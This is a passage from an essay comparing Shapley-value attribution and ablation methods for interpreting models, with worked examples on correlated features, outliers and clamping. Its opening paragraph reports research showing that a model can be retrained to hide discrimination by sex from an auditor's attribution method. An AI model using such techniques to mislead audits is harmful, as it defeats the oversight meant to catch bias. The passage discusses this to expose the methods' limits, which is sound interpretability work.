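Frye and colleagues show that someone could exploit this freedom to hide discrimination. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The new model made the same prediction as the old one in 98.5% of cases, but the credit assigned to sex fell to zero with independent replacement. With matching cases, the explanations for the two models were similar.

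Whether a score of zero is wrong depends on the question. If the new model ignores the entry for sex and infers sex from other entries, Janzing and colleagues' method correctly describes which inputs the model uses, but the zero would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether predictions still follow sex.

Frye and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from simulated data for which they knew the right explanation. They created 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy copies of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features followed the opposite value. They trained a detector that identified these outliers with 100% accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the most credit to the first five features.

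With independent replacement, about a quarter of the explanations were wrong when there was little noise and two thirds when there was more. Using matching cases produced far fewer errors, because independent replacement mixes features from points with different hidden values, which creates new outliers. The experiment shows that unnatural inputs can make an explanation wrong, but an outlier detector is an extreme case because it is designed to react to unnatural combinations.

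Another of their results counts against matching cases as a way to study mechanisms. They prove that as a model approaches perfect predictions, the explanation approaches a description of how well each feature predicts the outcome in the data. They confirmed this on a survey of drug use by training a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features. The accuracy each feature added across these models agreed with the explanation of the original model. This is useful for studying the data, but two perfect models would receive the same explanation however differently they worked inside, and researchers who ablate a network want to know about those differences.

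### Attempts at a compromise

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers one compromise between these positions by using knowledge of how the features affect each other in the world. It gives a feature zero credit only if the feature contributes neither directly nor through other features. For the model whose output is x1, suppose that x2 causes x1 in the world. Setting x2 to 1 then makes x1 equal to 1 as well, and x2 gets a credit of 0.25. If x1 causes x2, or if something else causes both, setting x2 has no effect on x1 and x2 gets a credit of 0.

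The order of a network's layers already provides this causal knowledge, but the problem remains for heads in the same layer, which can be perfectly correlated without affecting each other.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) continued the argument about unnatural inputs with the example of an image classifier that tends to output "dog" when many random pixels are black. If a method independently replaced pixels with black ones, its explanation of the classifier's output for a picture of a dog would partly reflect the classifier's reaction to black pixels.

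In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) criticise both sides, although Blöbaum and Minorics had earlier joined Janzing in defending independent replacement. They agree that intervening is the right way to measure a feature's effect, but they want to evaluate the model only where its behaviour matters. Their method sets the known features, draws the others independently, and discards any combination outside a chosen natural region.

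Restricting interventions to natural states doesn't help when x1 and x2 are always equal. With x2 set to 1, the method draws 0 or 1 for x1 and discards the 0, because (0, 1) isn't a natural state. The average output is then 1, and x2 gets the same undeserved credit of 0.25 as with matching cases.

Taufiq and colleagues' method is more useful when the correlation is imperfect. Suppose x1 and x2 agree on 90% of inputs and all four combinations count as natural. Averaging over matching cases still gives x2 a credit of 0.2, because knowing x2 makes x1 easier to predict. Their method discards none of these combinations, so it correctly gives x2 a credit of 0. But the result depends on which combinations count as natural. When the two variables differ on only one input in a million, x2's credit is 0 if those inputs count as natural and 0.25 if they don't.

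Taufiq and colleagues also reject a proposal by Yeh and colleagues to multiply the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that unlikely inputs count for less. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and follow standard normal distributions, and the output is exp(x1²/2). The density is proportional to exp(−x1²/2 − x2²/2), so the product is proportional to exp(−x2²/2). The method would give x1 no credit, although x1 is the only variable the model uses.

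### Whether x2 belongs to the mechanism

In the network that adds 100 when x1 and x2 differ, both sides can give a reasonable account of x2's role. The network compares the two variables on every run, so x2 belongs in a full description of what it computes, and a researcher would need to know about the comparison to predict the network's response to an unusual input. But x2 doesn't help explain why the output was 1 rather than 0, the only other output that occurs naturally, because no change to x2 can produce 0 while x1 is 1.

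Inside a neural network, researchers can examine the steps between the altered variable and the output, which attribution methods usually can't do. Suppose one unit detects whether x1 and x2 differ, and it is 0 on every natural input. If we resample x2 alone but clamp later units to their natural range, as Liu and Chen do, the unit stays at 0 and the output stays at 1. In the network whose output is x2, clamping changes nothing and the average output is still 0.5. Researchers can thus use the unnatural state to separate the two variables without letting the difference-detecting unit distort the result.

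The formula 101 × x1 − 100 × x2 is a harder case. If one unit contributes 101 × x1 and another −100 × x2, both are active when x1 and x2 are 1. After x2 changes to 0, each unit still has a value that occurs on natural inputs, so clamping leaves the average at 51. This seems right, because x2 subtracted 100 in the original run. But another network could compute x1 − x2 in a single unit, multiply the result by 100 and add x1. Its output would be the same for every combination of x1 and x2, natural or not. The unit would always be 0 on natural inputs, though, so clamping would keep the output at 1. Comparing outputs alone therefore cannot determine whether x2 contributes to the normal computation, because that depends on how the network carries out the calculation.

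Like clamping in general, this combination often misses hidden pathways that work through unusual combinations of ordinary values. A researcher can also look for inputs that separate the variables naturally. Two heads that always agree on IOI prompts may disagree on prompts with three names or in ordinary prose. If the network adds 100 on such an input, the addition is part of its natural behaviour on the wider set of inputs, and the researcher can observe it without intervening. If the heads agree on every input anyone can find, only an unnatural state can separate them.
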